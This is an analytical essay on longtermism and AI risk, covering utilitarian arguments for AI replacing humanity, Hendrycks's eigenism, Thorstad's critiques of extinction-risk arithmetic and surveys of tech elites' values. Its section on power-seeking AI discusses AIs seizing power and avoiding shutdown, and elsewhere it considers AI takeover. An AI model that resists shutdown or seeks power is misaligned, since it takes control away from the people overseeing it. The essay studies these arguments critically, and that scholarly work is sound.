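Hendrycks suggests that once AI can do most AI research, the US government should block the influence of utilitarian "insider threats" at AI companies. That would mean judging employees by their moral philosophy. A company could get much of the same protection by ensuring that no employee can release a powerful model alone.

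### Replies from utilitarians

Effective altruists answered Hendrycks in a forum discussion, *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA’s*. One commenter argued that utilitarians can want people to survive and stay in control because AIs might have no wellbeing, or might suffer. The possibility that AIs have no wellbeing is a weaker reason than it seems. If AIs have only a 10% chance of being conscious, but conscious AIs would get a thousand times as much wellbeing as people from the same resources, the expected wellbeing of AIs is still a hundred times that of people. The risk of suffering is a stronger reason, because an equal chance of equally intense misery would cancel the expected gain.

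Uncertainty about whether AIs can be happy is a better argument for waiting. Extinction is permanent, while by Bostrom's arithmetic a delay of centuries would lose almost no value by comparison. A careful utilitarian would therefore keep people in charge until the question was settled, but would no longer have this reason to wait if it turned out that AIs could be happy.

The same commenter complained that Hendrycks treats impartiality as wrong because he dislikes its conclusions. Slave owners would also have disliked being told to count everyone equally. The warning is fair because people may be biased judges of whether people should be replaced. But impartiality alone doesn't justify replacement. Someone can count an AI's pain exactly as much as a person's and still believe that people have a right not to be killed, or that there is no duty to create new happy beings. Replacement follows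 only if wellbeing is all that matters and the wellbeing of new beings can make up for the loss of existing ones. Hendrycks's objection is therefore strong against total utilitarianism but much weaker against equal concern for AIs.

Another commenter argued that successionists need to solve the alignment problem too, because an AI with arbitrary goals wouldn't fill the universe with wellbeing, whether human or artificial. Someone pointed out in reply that an AI told to maximise its own wellbeing might succeed while doing many other things nobody intended. The argument still gives most utilitarians good reason to oppose careless development. But it offers people little reassurance about the result, since an AI perfectly aligned with total utilitarianism might decide to replace them.

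### Eigenism

In *Eigenism*, Hendrycks (2026) proposes an alternative theory of the same name, from the German prefix "eigen", meaning "own". Under this theory, a person should weight each being's wellbeing, *w*, by its connectedness to that person, *c*, and choose whatever makes the total, Σ *c* × *w*, as large as possible. Egoists give themselves a weight of 1 and everyone else 0, while utilitarians give everyone the same weight. An eigenist's weights fall gradually from the self to family, friends and strangers.

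Connectedness measures how much another being carries of a person's identity, such as their memories, values and relationships. Beings that carry the same part of that identity split the credit for it, so a memory that only two people share counts for a lot, while speaking English counts for almost nothing. Hendrycks estimates the weights for a typical person and stresses that they are only illustrative.

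| Being | Weight of each | Weight of the whole group |
|---|---|---|
| The person | 0.577 | 0.577 |
| Only child | 0.085 | 0.085 |
| Close AI companion, if conscious | 0.070 | 0.070 |
| Best friend | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| Family dog | 0.0038 | 0.0038 |
| Strangers from the same culture (300 million) | 7.5 × 10⁻¹² | 0.0022 |
| Foreign strangers (7.8 billion) | 6.3 × 10⁻¹³ | 0.0049 |

The theory explains why a parent may save their own child from a fire instead of two strangers, and why the mayor of Chicago shouldn't sell the city's parks to buy a supercomputer that feels intense pleasure. It also makes it much harder to justify replacing humanity with AIs just because there would be more of them. A trillion AIs with no history among people would share a fixed amount of credit, so adding another trillion would achieve almost nothing.

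Eigenism offers less protection against Nozick's original utility monster, because its formula limits how much weight a crowd can have but not how much wellbeing one being can have. On these figures, a single AI as distant as a foreign stranger would outweigh a person if it gained more than about 900 billion times what the person lost. Eigenism makes this outcome unlikely but does not rule it out.

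The main objection to eigenism is that it permits partiality towards one's own group. A commenter in the forum discussion noticed that the formula gives the family dog about three-quarters of the weight of all foreign strangers combined. The comparison is slightly unfair, since a dog may have less wellbeing at stake than a person. But the formula gives a parent's own child 17 times the weight of all those strangers, so a parent who followed it literally would let billions of foreigners die to save that child.

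Hendrycks argues that this is not tribalism because traits such as race are so widely shared that they carry almost no weight. He adds that people have further reasons not to harm strangers, since everyone benefits from a society that condemns cruelty. But small weights can decide a choice between two groups of strangers. In his table, a stranger from the same culture counts about 12 times as much as a foreign one, so the formula favours saving a million strangers from the same culture over ten million foreign ones.

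Eigenism may not keep humans ahead of AIs either. Shulman and Bostrom had already observed that a rule of favouring those closest to us would also cover AIs that serve as assistants and advisers. In the table, a conscious AI companion has 14 times the weight of all foreign strangers combined. Hendrycks welcomes such bonds because he hopes that an AI that shares a long history with someone would protect that person as part of itself. These bonds would also give the companies that own the companions a great deal of power over their customers.

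## Whether the arithmetic of the far future holds

Hendrycks asks whose wellbeing a utilitarian would promote, but longtermists also need the future to contain a vast amount of it. The result of Greaves and MacAskill's comparison with malaria nets depends mostly on their main estimate of 10²⁴ future people. Crary rejects this kind of calculation altogether. The philosopher David Thorstad accepts it, including total utilitarianism, but argues in *High risk, low reward* that it often gives a far smaller result. He also finds that people who think extinction is likely usually have less reason to treat preventing it as overwhelmingly important.

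### Thorstad's simple model

Suppose every century of human life has the same value, *v*, and the same risk of extinction, *r*. Humanity gets the value of this century only if it survives it, which has a probability of 1 − *r*. It gets the value of the next only if it survives both, with a probability of (1 − *r*)², and so on. The expected value of the future is the sum of all these terms:

*v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)² + *v*(1 − *r*)³ + … = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*

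If *v* is 1 and the risk per century, *r*, is 20%, the sum is 0.8/0.2, or 4. An endless series of possible centuries is then worth only as much as four certain ones, because humanity probably won't reach most of them. If *r* is 0.1%, the sum is 999.

Suppose someone cuts this century's risk by a fraction *f* and leaves later risks alone. The chance of surviving the century rises by *fr*. Surviving it is worth *v*/*r*, the value of this century plus the expected value of all later ones. The gain is therefore *fr* × *v*/*r* = *fv*.

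Halving this century's risk adds the same value whether the risk is high or low. If one century is worth 1, halving a 20% risk adds 10 percentage points to the chance of reaching a future worth 5, which raises the total by 0.5, from 4 to 4.5. Halving a 2% risk adds only one percentage point, but the future is then worth 50, so the gain is again 0.5. Removing this century's risk completely would add only the value of one century. If the reductions are instead equal in percentage points, they are worth less on the pessimistic estimate, because taking one point off a 20% risk is worth a tenth as much as taking one point off a 2% risk.

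Thorstad tests several assumptions that might support the larger estimates. If value grows linearly, so that the tenth century is worth ten times the first, halving a 20% risk this century adds 2.5 times the first century's value. If value grows with the cube of time, as it might for a civilisation spreading through space in every direction, the same halving adds about 300 times that value, still far below the trillions in Greaves and MacAskill's table. Halving the risk in every future century at once, which nobody knows how to do, adds only 5 times that value if each century is worth the same.

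Applying Thorstad's model to Greaves and MacAskill's figures removes the astronomical estimates of lives saved by AI safety spending, but it doesn't necessarily make malaria nets a better use of money. With ten billion people and a constant 20% risk per century, surviving this century is worth 50 billion lives. They think $100 buys a one-in-a-trillion chance of preventing a catastrophe, which would then save an expected 0.05 lives instead of a trillion. Spent on malaria nets, $100 saves 0.025. But Greaves and MacAskill assumed that the risk from AI was only 0.1%. If it is 10%, and the same money still removes the same fraction of it, $100 saves 5 lives.

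*The Paradox of Doom* (2025), an economics paper, argues that people who expect humanity to die out soon have less reason to invest in anything with later benefits, including preventing extinction. The paper suggests this as one explanation for low spending on reducing pandemic and AI risks, and recommends binding international agreements to counteract it.

### A time of perils

The numbers become large again if the danger is temporary. If the risk is 20% this century and 0.1% in every century afterwards, surviving this century is worth 1,000, so the future as a whole is worth 800. Halving this century's risk raises that to 900, a gain of 100 instead of 0.5.

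Thorstad uses the astronomer Carl Sagan's phrase "time of perils" for a dangerous period followed by lasting safety. The table applies Thorstad's formula to the same halving of a 20% risk and gives the gain as a number of centuries like this one.

| Length of the dangerous period | Later risk 1% per century | Later risk 0.1% | Later risk 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 century | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 2 centuries | 8.1 | 80 | 800 |
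| 5 centuries | 4.4 | 41 | 410 |
| 10 centuries | 1.8 | 14 | 135 |
| 20 centuries | 0.6 | 1.9 | 15 |
| 50 centuries | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The arithmetic holds only if the dangerous period is short and the safety afterwards is nearly complete. Thorstad compares a person who has a 20% chance of dying each day this weekend with one who faces the same daily risk for a year. The first should spend heavily on staying alive, but the second will almost certainly die whatever happens today and might do better to enjoy the time left.

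History gives some evidence that high risk is unusual. *Homo sapiens* has survived about 3,000 centuries, which would be practically impossible if each had carried a 20% risk of extinction. But this doesn't show that the risk will fall again. If it is high now because people have invented dangerous technologies, later inventions could be even more dangerous.

Sagan and Toby Ord hope that humanity will grow wise enough to manage its powers, partly by becoming more united and more patient. Thorstad finds this too vague to support a fall in risk from 20% to 0.1%. A world government, for instance, would have at most about 20 times as many citizens as one of today's most populous countries, and so at most about 20 times as much reason to protect them.

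Leopold Aschenbrenner, who later worked at OpenAI, makes a more precise argument. As people get richer, another dollar of consumption adds less to their lives, while survival becomes more valuable to them. In his economic model, a society that allocates its resources well therefore moves workers and research into safety until the risk falls towards zero. Thorstad calls this one of the best arguments available, but he points out that consumption causes the danger in Aschenbrenner's model, whereas most pessimists worry about technology itself. Safety technology can also be dangerous, because a system that can push an asteroid away from Earth can also push one towards it. Countries also don't allocate resources well when most of the benefit goes to foreigners and people not yet born.

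Settling other planets would protect humanity against asteroids and volcanoes, but Ord estimates the total existential risk from natural causes at one in 10,000 over the next century, compared with one in six for existential risk overall. An AI able to take control of Earth could presumably reach a colony on Mars. People spread across many star systems would be much safer, but spreading that far would take millennia, and by then the gain shown in the table would have almost vanished.

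That leaves AI, which Thorstad sets aside as too large a subject for the paper. Many people who worry about AI think that an aligned superintelligence would end the dangerous period by stopping misaligned AIs, engineered pandemics and wars. Carl Shulman, Bostrom's co-author on digital minds, thinks civilisation is more than 50% likely to become that secure.

In a 2023 report for the think tank Rethink Priorities, David Bernard identified 18 premises this argument might need. Aligned AI would have to be capable enough to deal with every other serious risk, including ones nobody has thought of. It would have to stay aligned indefinitely and never come under the control of people who would misuse it. The long future that followed would also have to be good, for animals and digital minds as well as people. If all 18 premises were necessary and independent, and each had a 75% chance of being true,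 the chance of all of them being true would be only 0.56%. Bernard warns against taking the figure literally. The premises aren't independent, since an AI able to prevent pandemics could probably stop misaligned AIs too, and the argument may not need all of them.

*Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, a reply on an effective altruist forum, says that longtermists only need to give some chance to a time of perils. Suppose someone thinks there is a 90% chance that the risk stays at 20% forever and a 10% chance that it falls to 0.1% after this century. Halving this century's risk then adds about 10 on average, roughly 20 times as much as in the simple model. If the risk would instead fall to one in a million per century, halving this century's risk adds about 10,000. *Extinction risk and longtermism* similarly quotes Nick Beckstead, who thinks it overconfident to be nearly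 certain that humanity will, or won't, last a billion years.

This reply works, and a 10% chance is not tiny. But it changes the argument. As a commenter on the forum post observed, longtermists began by claiming that some technologies are very dangerous, and now they need one of those technologies to remove all the other dangers. Someone who expects aligned AI to bring lasting safety has a reason to want it built, and perhaps built soon if the other dangers are serious. That premise suits AI companies much better than a general warning about their products would.

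### Doubts about power-seeking AI

The value of AI safety also depends on how large the danger is. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, questions one of the main arguments that it is large. The argument begins with "instrumental convergence", the idea that things such as money, computing power and not being switched off are useful for almost any goal. An AI designed to cure cancer and one designed to win at chess would both do better with more power, so both might try to take it from people.

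Thorstad accepts that power is useful but says the argument depends on a much stronger claim, that many AIs would pursue power far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. An AI might also have values that conflict with seizing power.

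Alexander Turner and his colleagues tried to formalize the argument mathematically. In one of their examples, an agent can shut down, which puts it in a single state it can never leave, or enter one of two rooms, each containing several states it can move between. Randomly shuffling the rewards among all the states usually puts the highest reward in a room, so for most shuffles the agent does better by avoiding shutdown.

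Thorstad answers by replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states where the agent counts sheep and which it can't leave. Dreamland has more states than either room, so by the same theorem most shuffles favour going there. If counting states were a good way to predict how a trained agent will behave, engineers could make AIs safe by offering them Dreamland, which is hard to believe. It seems to be a poor way to predict this, because developers don't assign an AI's values by shuffling them.

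His evidence that training produces decent values is weaker. He asked OpenAI's GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, and it refused. GPT-4o was an old model by June 2026, and it was answering a question, which is much easier than behaving well through a long task with tools and a goal to meet. The paper shows that a prominent argument for expecting catastrophe is incomplete, but developers could still produce dangerous AIs in ways the argument doesn't describe.

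Thorstad connects this to longtermism because many longtermists call AI the largest existential risk of the century. If their arguments for that claim are weak, poverty and climate change become relatively more important. But doubts about AI risk alone can't shift priorities this way. If the risk were only 0.001%, a hundredth of what Greaves and MacAskill assume, $100 spent on AI safety would still save ten billion lives on their main estimate. A critic also has to show that the expected future is much smaller than they estimate.

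### Effects nobody can predict

Almost anything a person does has consequences that continue for centuries. A child saved by a malaria net may have thousands of descendants, one of whom could start or prevent a war. Philosophers call the problem of judging such distant effects "cluelessness". If nobody can tell whether an action's distant effects are good or bad, large estimates of future value can't help anyone decide what to do.

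Longtermists argue that unknown effects cancel out when they are symmetrical. As far as anyone knows, a child saved from malaria is no more likely to have a murderous descendant than a heroic one. The problem is harder when there are real reasons to expect both benefit and harm. Research that makes AI follow instructions may prevent a disaster, but it also makes AI a better product, which attracts investment and could bring dangerous systems sooner. Nobody has measured which effect is larger. With 10²⁴ lives at stake, a small error about the balance could turn an enormous expected benefit into an enormous expected harm.

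Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), by MacAskill, argues that even the benefits of preventing human extinction are less certain than they seem. He thinks that if humans died out but most other mammals survived, another species would more likely than not build a civilisation eventually. If none did, he gives about a 50% chance that aliens would settle this part of the universe. Together, these possibilities could lower the value of preventing human extinction by around 75%, if the civilisations that replaced ours were as good.

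He also points out that an AI that killed everyone would probably build its own civilisation. Preventing an AI takeover therefore improves the far future only if human civilisation would be better than the AI's, and someone who claims to be clueless about which futures are better has no obvious grounds for assuming that it would be.

MacAskill replies that distant effects don't always fade. Societies have changed constantly so far, but they could still settle into a lasting state, just as a roulette ball moves unpredictably until it lands in a slot. Rulers who used AI to make their values permanent could keep a copy of the original system and use it to check that later versions hadn't drifted from its goals. MacAskill expects events this century to resolve about a third of the uncertainty over how good the future will be.

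If he is right, people can affect the far future, but they still have to know which actions would make it better. It is fairly safe to assume that a permanent dictatorship would be worse than most alternatives, but few other predictions over a million years are as easy to make.

### Tiny probabilities

If options are ranked by expected value, a large enough benefit can make up for any chance of achieving it, however small. Critics call a theory "fanatical" if it ranks a minute chance of something vast above the certainty of something very good. *Contra Thorstad* accepts this. It supposes a 0.01% chance that the future could hold 10⁵² happy people. Lowering extinction risk by one part in 10²⁰ would then be worth 10²⁸ expected lives, far more than have ever existed, even though the reduction would almost certainly make no difference.

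Reasoning like this is easy to exploit. A stranger could promise to save 10⁵⁰ people in another universe in return for someone's wallet, and a person who strictly maximised expected value would have to hand it over even if they thought the story had only a one-in-10³⁰ chance of being true. Infinite values make the problem worse. The forum post suggests that reducing extinction risk has infinite expected value because there is some chance of creating infinitely many happy minds. A commenter replied that every other action then has infinite expected value too, since it leaves some chance of the same result, so the calculation can't rank them.

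But refusing to be fanatical also creates problems. Suppose someone can save 1,000 people for certain, and is then offered a series of trades. Each trade lowers the chance of success by 1% of its current level and multiplies the number of people saved by ten, so each seems worth taking. After 2,000 trades, the chance of saving anyone is about two in a billion. Someone who rejects this final gamble has to reject one of the trades that led to it, and it's hard to say which. Ignoring all probabilities below some threshold doesn't help much, because a million factories could each impose a negligible risk on the same town and together destroy it.

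Greaves and MacAskill's own figures are less extreme. The full $1 billion buys a chance of one in 100,000, though this sounds fanatical when stated as one in a trillion per $100. Voters and vaccine researchers also make small contributions to large results. The fanaticism objection has more force against the premise that a vast future is possible at all. It should worry someone who lets a one-in-a-billion chance of lasting safety settle every decision, but someone who puts that chance at 10% needn't worry much.

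### Whether more people make the world better

The calculations so far count each happy life as a gain. Adding up wellbeing this way can favor a huge population whose lives are barely worth living over a smaller, flourishing one, which the philosopher Derek Parfit called the "repugnant conclusion". Ten billion people with 100 units of wellbeing each have a total of one trillion units, while two trillion people with one unit each have two trillion, so total utilitarianism ranks the second world higher. AI makes this scenario less remote, because a company might one day be able to run trillions of barely contented digital minds with the resources needed for a few billion flourishing ones.

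Some utilitarians accept the conclusion, arguing that intuitions about trillions of people are unreliable. Others cite several impossibility theorems, which show that no theory of population can satisfy every principle that seems obvious. Under a theory that counts only lives above some decent minimum, the large number of future people still supports longtermism if those people live well, but under a theory that ranks worlds by average wellbeing, a trillion more people add nothing unless they raise the average.

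Jan Narveson and Johann Frick, whom Thorstad cites, go further and doubt that creating happy people makes the world better at all. On this view, people have moral reasons to make others happy but not to create more happy people. Few couples think they wrong anyone by not having a child. If Narveson and Frick are right, nearly all of the 10²⁴ lives no longer count toward the case for preventing extinction, and Greaves and MacAskill concede that the case may then fail.

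This neutrality is hard to defend. Suppose a couple could have a child with a good life or, by waiting a year, a different child with a much better one. If having either child is exactly as good as having none, the two choices must be equally good, but waiting seems better. A defender can reply that having a child is neither better nor worse than having none, nor exactly as good. This avoids the contradiction but leaves it unclear how to weigh new lives against anything else. Most people also think it would be wrong to create a child whose life would be nothing but agony, so a defender has to explain why future misery counts against creating someone when future happiness doesn't count in favour.

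### The case without the far future

Even if these objections hold, governments have reason to address the danger from AI, because a catastrophe would kill people alive now. Shulman and Thornley (2023), in *How much should governments pay to prevent catastrophes?*, argue that standard cost-benefit analysis already supports much more spending on preventing nuclear wars, pandemics and AI disasters. They think democratic governments should not rely on the longtermist argument, because it would also justify imposing extreme burdens on the present generation for very small reductions in risk.

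In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) estimates how much spending is justified by the risk to people alive today. American policymakers value preventing one death at about $10 million. At that rate, avoiding a 1% chance of dying is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's economic output per head. If the danger falls within the next 20 years, spending 5% of national output a year could be justified, depending on how much the spending reduces the risk. Jones compares this with Covid, when the United States gave up about 4% of its output to deal with a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. In most of the scenarios he models, spending at least 1% a year is worthwhile even if future generations are given no weight.

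These figures also depend on guesses. Someone who puts the risk from AI at one in a million should pay only $10 to avoid it, and no amount of spending is worthwhile if nobody knows how to make AI safer. But unlike an estimate of how many people will live in the Virgo Supercluster, these guesses are about the next few decades, so evidence can correct them in time to affect decisions.

The recommended sums are also close to longtermist ones. Greaves and Tarsney's minimal longtermism might need less than 2% of world output, and Jones arrives at 1% or more for the United States without counting anyone unborn. At that level, a longtermist and a voter who cares only about people now alive could support the same budget. They would disagree about whether to keep spending once the danger to living people was small, and about how long to delay an AI that might cure living people's diseases.

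## How the values of technology elites compare with the public's

Critics doubt that the people who build and fund AI share the public's values in general, even if a longtermist and an ordinary voter might agree on a budget for AI safety. Researchers have surveyed founders, counted the words in billionaires' tweets and put the same questions to AI experts and the public. In these studies, founders differ from other Americans most clearly over regulation, and experts expect much more good from AI than the public does. Most Americans say they are worried about extinction too, although critics often call this fear an elite preoccupation.

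### Founders

The main survey of founders' politics dates from February 2017, almost six years before ChatGPT. For *Predispositions and the Political Behavior of American Economic Elites* (2018), Broockman, Ferenstein and Malhotra contacted 4,245 founders and chief executives listed in Crunchbase, a database of technology companies. Of these, 691 replied, and they analysed the 603 who were American citizens or residents. They put the same questions to 1,152 political donors and 1,636 members of the public.

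Most of the founders held left-wing views on nearly everything except regulation. Three-quarters had supported Hillary Clinton in 2016, and 9% had supported Trump. Higher taxes on people making over $1 million a year had the support of 83%, and 82% wanted universal healthcare even if it meant raising taxes. But 82% also wanted the government to make it easier to fire workers, and 74% wanted trade unions to lose influence, compared with 33% of Democrats in the general public.

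| View | Founders | Democratic donors | Democrats (public) | Republicans (public) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax the wealthy for social programmes, and regulate business tightly | 18% | 63% | 54% | 29% |
| Tax the wealthy, but don't regulate tightly | 60% | 35% | 36% | 35% |
| Regulate tightly, but don't tax the wealthy | 3% | 1% | 6% | 9% |
| Do neither | 19% | 2% | 4% | 27% |
| Government should provide only defence and police (separate question) | 24% | 5% | 44% | 63% |

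In the last row, ordinary Democrats were nearly twice as likely as founders to want a minimal state, which counts against the stereotype of the libertarian founder.

Technology founders and ordinary Democrats disagreed about particular rules, especially those protecting workers, much more than about regulation in general. When Broockman and colleagues asked whether government regulation of business does more harm than good, agreement on a four-point scale averaged 2.61 among founders, 2.58 among ordinary Democrats and only 1.67 among Democratic donors. They describe founders' views on regulation as close to those of Republican donors, which is true of their overall index, covering firing workers, Uber, drones and self-driving cars, among other things.

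The survey is a limited guide to the technology elite. Only 16% of those contacted replied, and founders whose companies had closed were less likely to reply. Most respondents were millionaires, but a typical one ran a firm of about 100 people, far smaller than Musk's or Altman's companies. The index also didn't cover AI or future generations.

More recent evidence about founders comes from journalists. Fortune (2025) describes chief executives, founders and venture capitalists moving towards conservative or libertarian politics while many of their staff stay liberal. Riccardi (2025), in *Even as tech bosses swing to the right*, reports that almost seven in ten people in Silicon Valley vote against Trump, though that figure includes people outside the tech industry, such as teachers and nurses. Neither article measures how many founders have changed their political views, and the investors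 who make headlines may not be typical.

Some founders could have changed parties without changing their values. A founder who wanted higher taxes and lighter regulation in 2017 agreed with Democrats on taxes and Republicans on regulation. If regulation of their industry then became the more pressing issue, they might have moved right while still holding every view they had given the researchers.

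### What billionaires and executives write

Very rich people seldom answer surveys. For *A class for itself?*, Brockmann, Drews and Torpey (2021) approached the 100 richest people in technology, as ranked by Forbes in 2017, but got only one face-to-face interview. So they studied what these people had published, including 49,790 tweets from the 30 who had verified accounts in English. They compared these tweets with the same number from random American users.

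The billionaires used words connected with merit in 4,633 tweets, compared with 2,267 for the ordinary users. Brockmann and colleagues conclude that the technology elite has a more meritocratic worldview. But the study's list of merit words includes "great", "value", "edge" and "plus", so a chief executive's tweet about a great new phone would add to the count. "New" and "great" were the words the billionaires used most. Their higher count may mainly reflect executives using Twitter to promote their companies.

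Their finding about democracy is weaker still. They argue that the billionaires deny a link between money and democracy, because words for the two were almost uncorrelated in the billionaires' tweets (0.01). But the correlation was almost as low among ordinary users (0.05), and people can tweet about money and democracy separately without denying a link between them. The list of democracy words also includes "popular" and "conference".

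The philanthropic statements are better evidence of what these people care about, or at least want to be seen caring about. Brockmann and colleagues read the mission statements of 60 foundations and 17 letters from technology billionaires who had signed the Giving Pledge, a promise to give away at least half of one's wealth. The billionaires often promised to make the world a better place, but no more often than other very rich people did. The foundations wrote most about education and research. Neither "state" nor "government" was among the 50 most common words in their statements, although governments pay for most of the world's schools. This fits Crary's complaint that rich donors overlook political change, though a foundation's mission statement would naturally describe its own work.

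*Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (Pérez-Urbina, 2025) is the closest study of executives who work on AI. The doctrine is excessive trust in technology's power to solve social problems. Pérez-Urbina identified 19 people who direct or fund leading AI companies, picked the seven who had written most about the subject and chose two texts by each, published between 2017 and 2025. The seven include Altman, Amodei, Andreessen and Google's Sundar Pichai. Sentences that predict a technological utopia count towards the doctrine, while proposals for laws and other non-technical remedies count against it. A text's score is the weighted number of sentences for the doctrine minus the weighted number against, per 1,000 words.

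The scores varied widely. Andreessen's manifesto and a 2024 essay by Altman were among the most enthusiastic texts, while Amodei's 2023 remarks on Anthropic's safety policy scored well toward the opposite end of the scale. Ten of the 14 texts both described a near-utopian future and claimed that technology is the main or inevitable cause of progress. Five of the seven writers scored higher in their later text. Pichai, for example, called for AI regulation in 2020 but celebrated a "golden age of innovation" in 2025.

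Pérez-Urbina warns that such differences may reflect the audience or the occasion rather than a change of belief. Another problem is that the scoring counts a technical remedy for a risk as support for the doctrine, so an executive who proposed better tests for dangerous models would score as more of a believer than one who never mentioned the danger. And because nobody has scored essays by ordinary people in the same way, the study can compare executives only with one another, not with the public.

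Other writers on AI are just as divided. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares Andreessen's manifesto with statements by Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and by DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded. Andreessen's highest priority is growth and individual achievement, MIRI's is human survival, and DAIR's is justice for marginalised communities. The paper uses one text from each camp, so it can only illustrate the range of views.

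### Staff, effective altruists and philosophers

Ordinary technology workers' values seem less unusual than their employers'. *The high-tech elite?* (Be'ery and Epstein, 2025) compares tech workers' values with other people's, using the European Social Survey from 2012 to 2020. The workers were liberal, highly valued individualism and openness to change, and cared about the welfare of people in general. But their values varied a lot and were not completely distinct from everyone else's. Staff at the leading AI companies, most of them in the United States, could be quite different.

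Effective altruists regularly survey themselves, and 2,078 people took part in 2024. Their median age was 31, 69% were men, 75% were white, and nearly 30% of those who named a university had attended one of the world's top 25. Seven in ten were on the left, 7% were libertarians and under 5% were on the right. The proportions of men and left-wingers had barely changed since the 2019 survey, when Rethink Charity reported that 71% were men and 72% were on the left. According to the *EA Survey 2024* results on geography, the share of respondents living in the San Francisco Bay Area has fallen since the early surveys, while London's has not. This gives little support to the idea that people from Silicon Valley are coming to dominate the movement's membership.

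Ballan also reports, in *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?*, that the average survey respondent would give 35% of the movement's resources to longtermist causes, 37% to helping people in the near term and 24% to helping animals in the near term. The most committed members would give 39% to longtermist causes. Respondents split into two camps on whether effects on the very long-term future are the most important consideration in doing good, and their average answer was near neutral. They also tended to doubt that most of the future's value will come from digital minds. Hendrycks's fears about utilitarians would be more pressing if they believed it would.

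So a typical effective altruist is not a strong longtermist. But nobody knows how well the survey respondents represent the movement, and people with weaker ties to it were probably less likely to answer. The averages also count a student and a billionaire equally, although a few donors supply much of the money. Evidence about those donors comes mainly from their grants and public statements, and they may be either more or less longtermist than the membership.

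Longtermist philosophers are probably more sympathetic to consequentialism than most philosophers. In a 2020 survey of academic philosophers by David Bourget and David Chalmers, only about three in ten accepted or leaned towards it. Greaves and MacAskill's argument for longtermism doesn't require consequentialism, but their best-known calculations use a utilitarian version of it.

### AI experts and the public

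The Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025) makes the most direct comparison. In 2024, Pew asked the same questions of 5,410 American adults and 1,013 experts identified among authors and speakers at AI conferences. It found that 56% of the experts but only 17% of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years. It also found that 47% of the experts were more excited than concerned about AI in daily life, compared with 11% of the public.

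Most of the public (58%) and most of the experts (56%) worried more that the government would regulate AI too little than that it would regulate it too much. Being optimistic about AI therefore doesn't imply sharing Andreessen's politics, since an expert can expect great benefits from AI and still not trust companies to deliver them unsupervised.

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked 111 experts when the world should build AGI, meaning AI better at scientific research than the best human scientists. Of these, 23% said as fast as possible, 28% soon but not that fast, 42% eventually but not soon, and 7% never. Among people in industry, 36% chose the fastest option, while three-quarters of the safety researchers preferred to wait. But the industry group had only 18 people and the safety group ten, and only a tenth of the experts Field contacted took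 part.

More than three-quarters of Field's experts agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. The least worried were the least familiar with ideas such as instrumental convergence, which most of the sample knew only by name or not at all. Field suggests that explaining these ideas better would help. But worry may lead to familiarity instead, because people who already find the danger plausible have more reason to read about it. Field also found that 57% thought some present or future AIs might deserve moral concern. Field didn't ask whether AIs should replace people, so the results can't be used to test Critch's estimates of how many professionals would accept that.

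The American public has not become more enthusiastic since. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, an AP-NORC poll from October 2026, found that 64% of adults held that view, including majorities of both parties, and only 8% thought AI was developing too slowly. Half of the experts in Field's survey wanted AGI soon or as fast as possible. The comparison is rough because the two surveys asked different questions nearly two years apart, but it is consistent with Pew's.

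Americans' views do not represent the world's, however. *Global Attitudes on AI 2026*, a survey of 32 countries by the polling firm Ipsos, found that people in Asia and Latin America were more excited about AI, while people in Europe and North America were more nervous. An American executive who wants AI to spread quickly may therefore agree more with people in Jakarta or São Paulo about AI than with other Americans. Ipsos usually polls online, which in poorer countries tends to reach city-dwellers with more money and education than average, so the regional gap among whole populations could be smaller or larger than the one it found.

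### Who worries about extinction

In a September 2026 Quinnipiac poll, 73% of respondents were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, according to Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI*. This result is hard to reconcile with the claim that only a wealthy clique takes the danger seriously.

It is easy to tell a pollster about a worry, and people who are concerned about extinction may still vote based on rents and hospital bills. The public may also have picked up the worry from the technology elite. If people are afraid mainly because they have heard AI executives warn of disaster, their fear isn't independent evidence that the danger is real. The fear would still be genuine, and politicians would have reason to respond to it.

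Most people who share this worry probably aren't longtermists. *Longtermism summary*, by DM, describes a small pilot study by Rethink Priorities that measured agreement with two short arguments. One was that people have a special obligation to those who are alive and in need today. The other was that influencing the distant future matters much more than anything else, because far more people could live then. On average, respondents agreed with the first and were neutral about the second. When the researchers offered practical choices, such as whether to spend money on hospitals or on reducing threats that might destroy humanity, respondents who put the living first were less likely to choose the longtermist option.

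The wording favored the first argument. That argument included the claim that ignoring people who need help now is heartless, while the second was an extreme form of strong longtermism that MacAskill's basic claim doesn't require. DM also suspects that many people were unsure what to make of the second argument. The evidence so far suggests that the public shares longtermists' fear of extinction more than their reason for it. A larger study could ask about the milder view that the long-term future is one important priority among several.

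### Wealth, profession and self-interest

Wealth alone does not explain technology elites' distinctive values, since Broockman and colleagues found that other rich people did not share them. Millionaires in the general public were more supportive of regulation than founders were and less supportive of redistribution. Founders' views also remained distinctive after the researchers adjusted for age, gender, education and income.

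Profession seems to matter more, even before people begin their careers. Broockman and colleagues surveyed students at Stanford, the university that produces the most technology founders in the United States. Given the same four options as the founders, 57% of computer science students chose taxing the wealthy without regulating business tightly, compared with 39% of biology students. Neither group had yet made a fortune to protect. People who like markets and new inventions may be drawn to technology, although some of the students presumably hoped to become founders themselves.

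On unions, however, the computer science students resembled other Democrats, while nearly three-quarters of founders wanted unions to be weaker. This is some evidence that running a company changes people's opinions about its workers. To confirm this, researchers would have to follow the same students for twenty years and see whose views changed.

The experts Pew surveyed also disagreed with each other. Those at universities had less confidence in AI companies than those at private companies, as one would expect if economic position affects people's judgement. But 63% of the men and only 36% of the women expected AI to be good for the country, a gap that employers' interests can't easily explain, since both groups worked in the same field. Effective altruists are also younger, more educated and more often male than the public, so a survey showing that they think differently wouldn't show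 whether money was part of the reason.

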